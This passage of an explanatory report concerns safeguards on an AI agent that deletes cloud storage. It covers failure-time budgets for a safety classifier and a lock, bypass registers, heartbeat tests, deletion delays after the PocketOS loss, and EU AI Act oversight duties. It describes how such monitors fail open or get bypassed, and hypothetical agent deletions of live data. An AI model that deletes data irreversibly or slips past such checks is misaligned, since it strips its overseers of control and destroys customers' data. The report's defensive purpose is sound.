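|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 2% | About 5 days |
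| Lock | 12.8% | About 18 hours |
| Both | 100% | About 2 hours |

If the company will accept no more than a tenth, it could give engineers five days to repair the classifier and 18 hours to repair the lock. If both are down, the agent should stop deleting immediately, because it could issue dozens of commands in two hours. When one check fails, an engineer should test the other immediately, as in the nuclear rules. If the lock passes, the true risk is well below 2% for the moment.

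A bypass should count as a failed check and have the same time limit. The bypass register should give the reason for the bypass and what protects the data in the meantime, as well as the person responsible and the end time. It is safer if the software creates the register entry and restores the check on time automatically. At the Metro, managers never saw the work order for the faulty circuit because staff had to create an incident ticket separately and nobody did.

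### Proof of life before an irreversible action

Limits of this kind help only if the company knows that a check is down. It can make that knowledge a condition of deletion. Before deleting a volume, the storage service, or a program through which every deletion has to pass, would ask for two things from each check:

1. A verdict on this particular command.
2. A correct response to a dangerous test command within the past ten minutes, called a proof of life.

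The deletion waits unless it has both a recent verdict and a recent proof of life. Both are needed because a broken classifier may answer "allow" to every command, and a proof of life does not show that the classifier reviewed this one. A newly installed tool that bypasses the classifier cannot supply a verdict, so its first deletion would be held and operators could discover the gap.

The agent must not be able to produce a proof, and its token must not work anywhere that doesn't enforce the condition. The company also needs to test the condition by sending a harmless deletion with an expired proof and confirming that the deletion is blocked. Otherwise, the program that enforces the condition could fail open without anyone noticing.

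Frequent test commands cost money and add load to the classifier. Partnership on AI warns that monitoring an agent can cost as much as running it, and that poorly calibrated monitoring can overwhelm the people who receive its alerts. The company can limit the cost by requiring proofs only for deletions it could not easily reverse.

### Delaying the deletion

A delay gives people time to find a failed check before its consequences become permanent. After the PocketOS loss in April 2026, the cloud provider Railway extended its 48-hour delay to cover requests from programs. Abdelwahab writes that the company also began to delay the deletion of backups and promised to review how customers choose a token's permissions.

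In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's forum, a customer reported losing a volume through the same interface on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS loss. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated, and that the 48-hour period applied only to the website.

Abdelwahab's description of the software behind the delay shows that a deletion request first marks the volume and calculates a deletion time. Administrators receive an email with a restoration link, according to a support bot's reply in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*. The volume is frozen until someone uses the link. According to the bot in *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), even Railway's staff cannot shorten the wait. This is inconvenient but useful, since an agent with a powerful token should not be able to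 skip the wait either.

The delay can also cause problems. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a customer could not set up a replacement service because the deleted volume still counted towards a storage limit, and asked for a way to force the deletion. Another provider, Snowflake, instead copies a block volume before deleting it and deletes the copy later, under a 2026 change described in *Snowpark Container Services job service*. The customer may have to pay for the copy.

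The delay is useful only if it is longer than the time it takes to detect a failed check and respond. Suppose the company compares the storage log with its verdicts every morning. The classifier fails on Friday at noon, and the agent deletes a live volume an hour later. Saturday's comparison shows the missing verdict, but nobody reads the result until Monday at nine. A 48-hour delay would have ended on Sunday, but a one-week delay would leave four days to restore the volume.

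That protects against an outage of the check, but not against every mistake. If the classifier mistakenly approved the deletion, the record would show nothing wrong, so both the delay and the backups would have to last longer than the longest gap between uses.

Delay can also protect other actions. A company can hold an outgoing email for ten minutes or a payment until the next morning. It can stop either one before it goes out, but only if cancellation works, so it should test cancellation too.

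### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in critical infrastructure. Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design these systems so that people can monitor them, notice anomalies, override their output and stop them. Providers must also enable those people to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on automated results.

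Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which they may achieve through means such as backups and fail-safe plans. The article sets no testing interval for backups and no limit on how long a failed one may stay hidden.

Neither article explicitly requires proof tests, seeded dangerous actions or heartbeats. A regulator could argue that a provider cannot show lasting robustness without testing its safety checks, but the text does not specify a method. Other articles require testing before sale, automatic logging, and monitoring after sale, which could help reveal a failed check. They set no limit comparable to the FAA's 1 in 1,000 for hidden failures.

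The duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery. An agent that only cleans up a company's cloud storage, even if it could destroy a lot of data, would probably fall into neither group.
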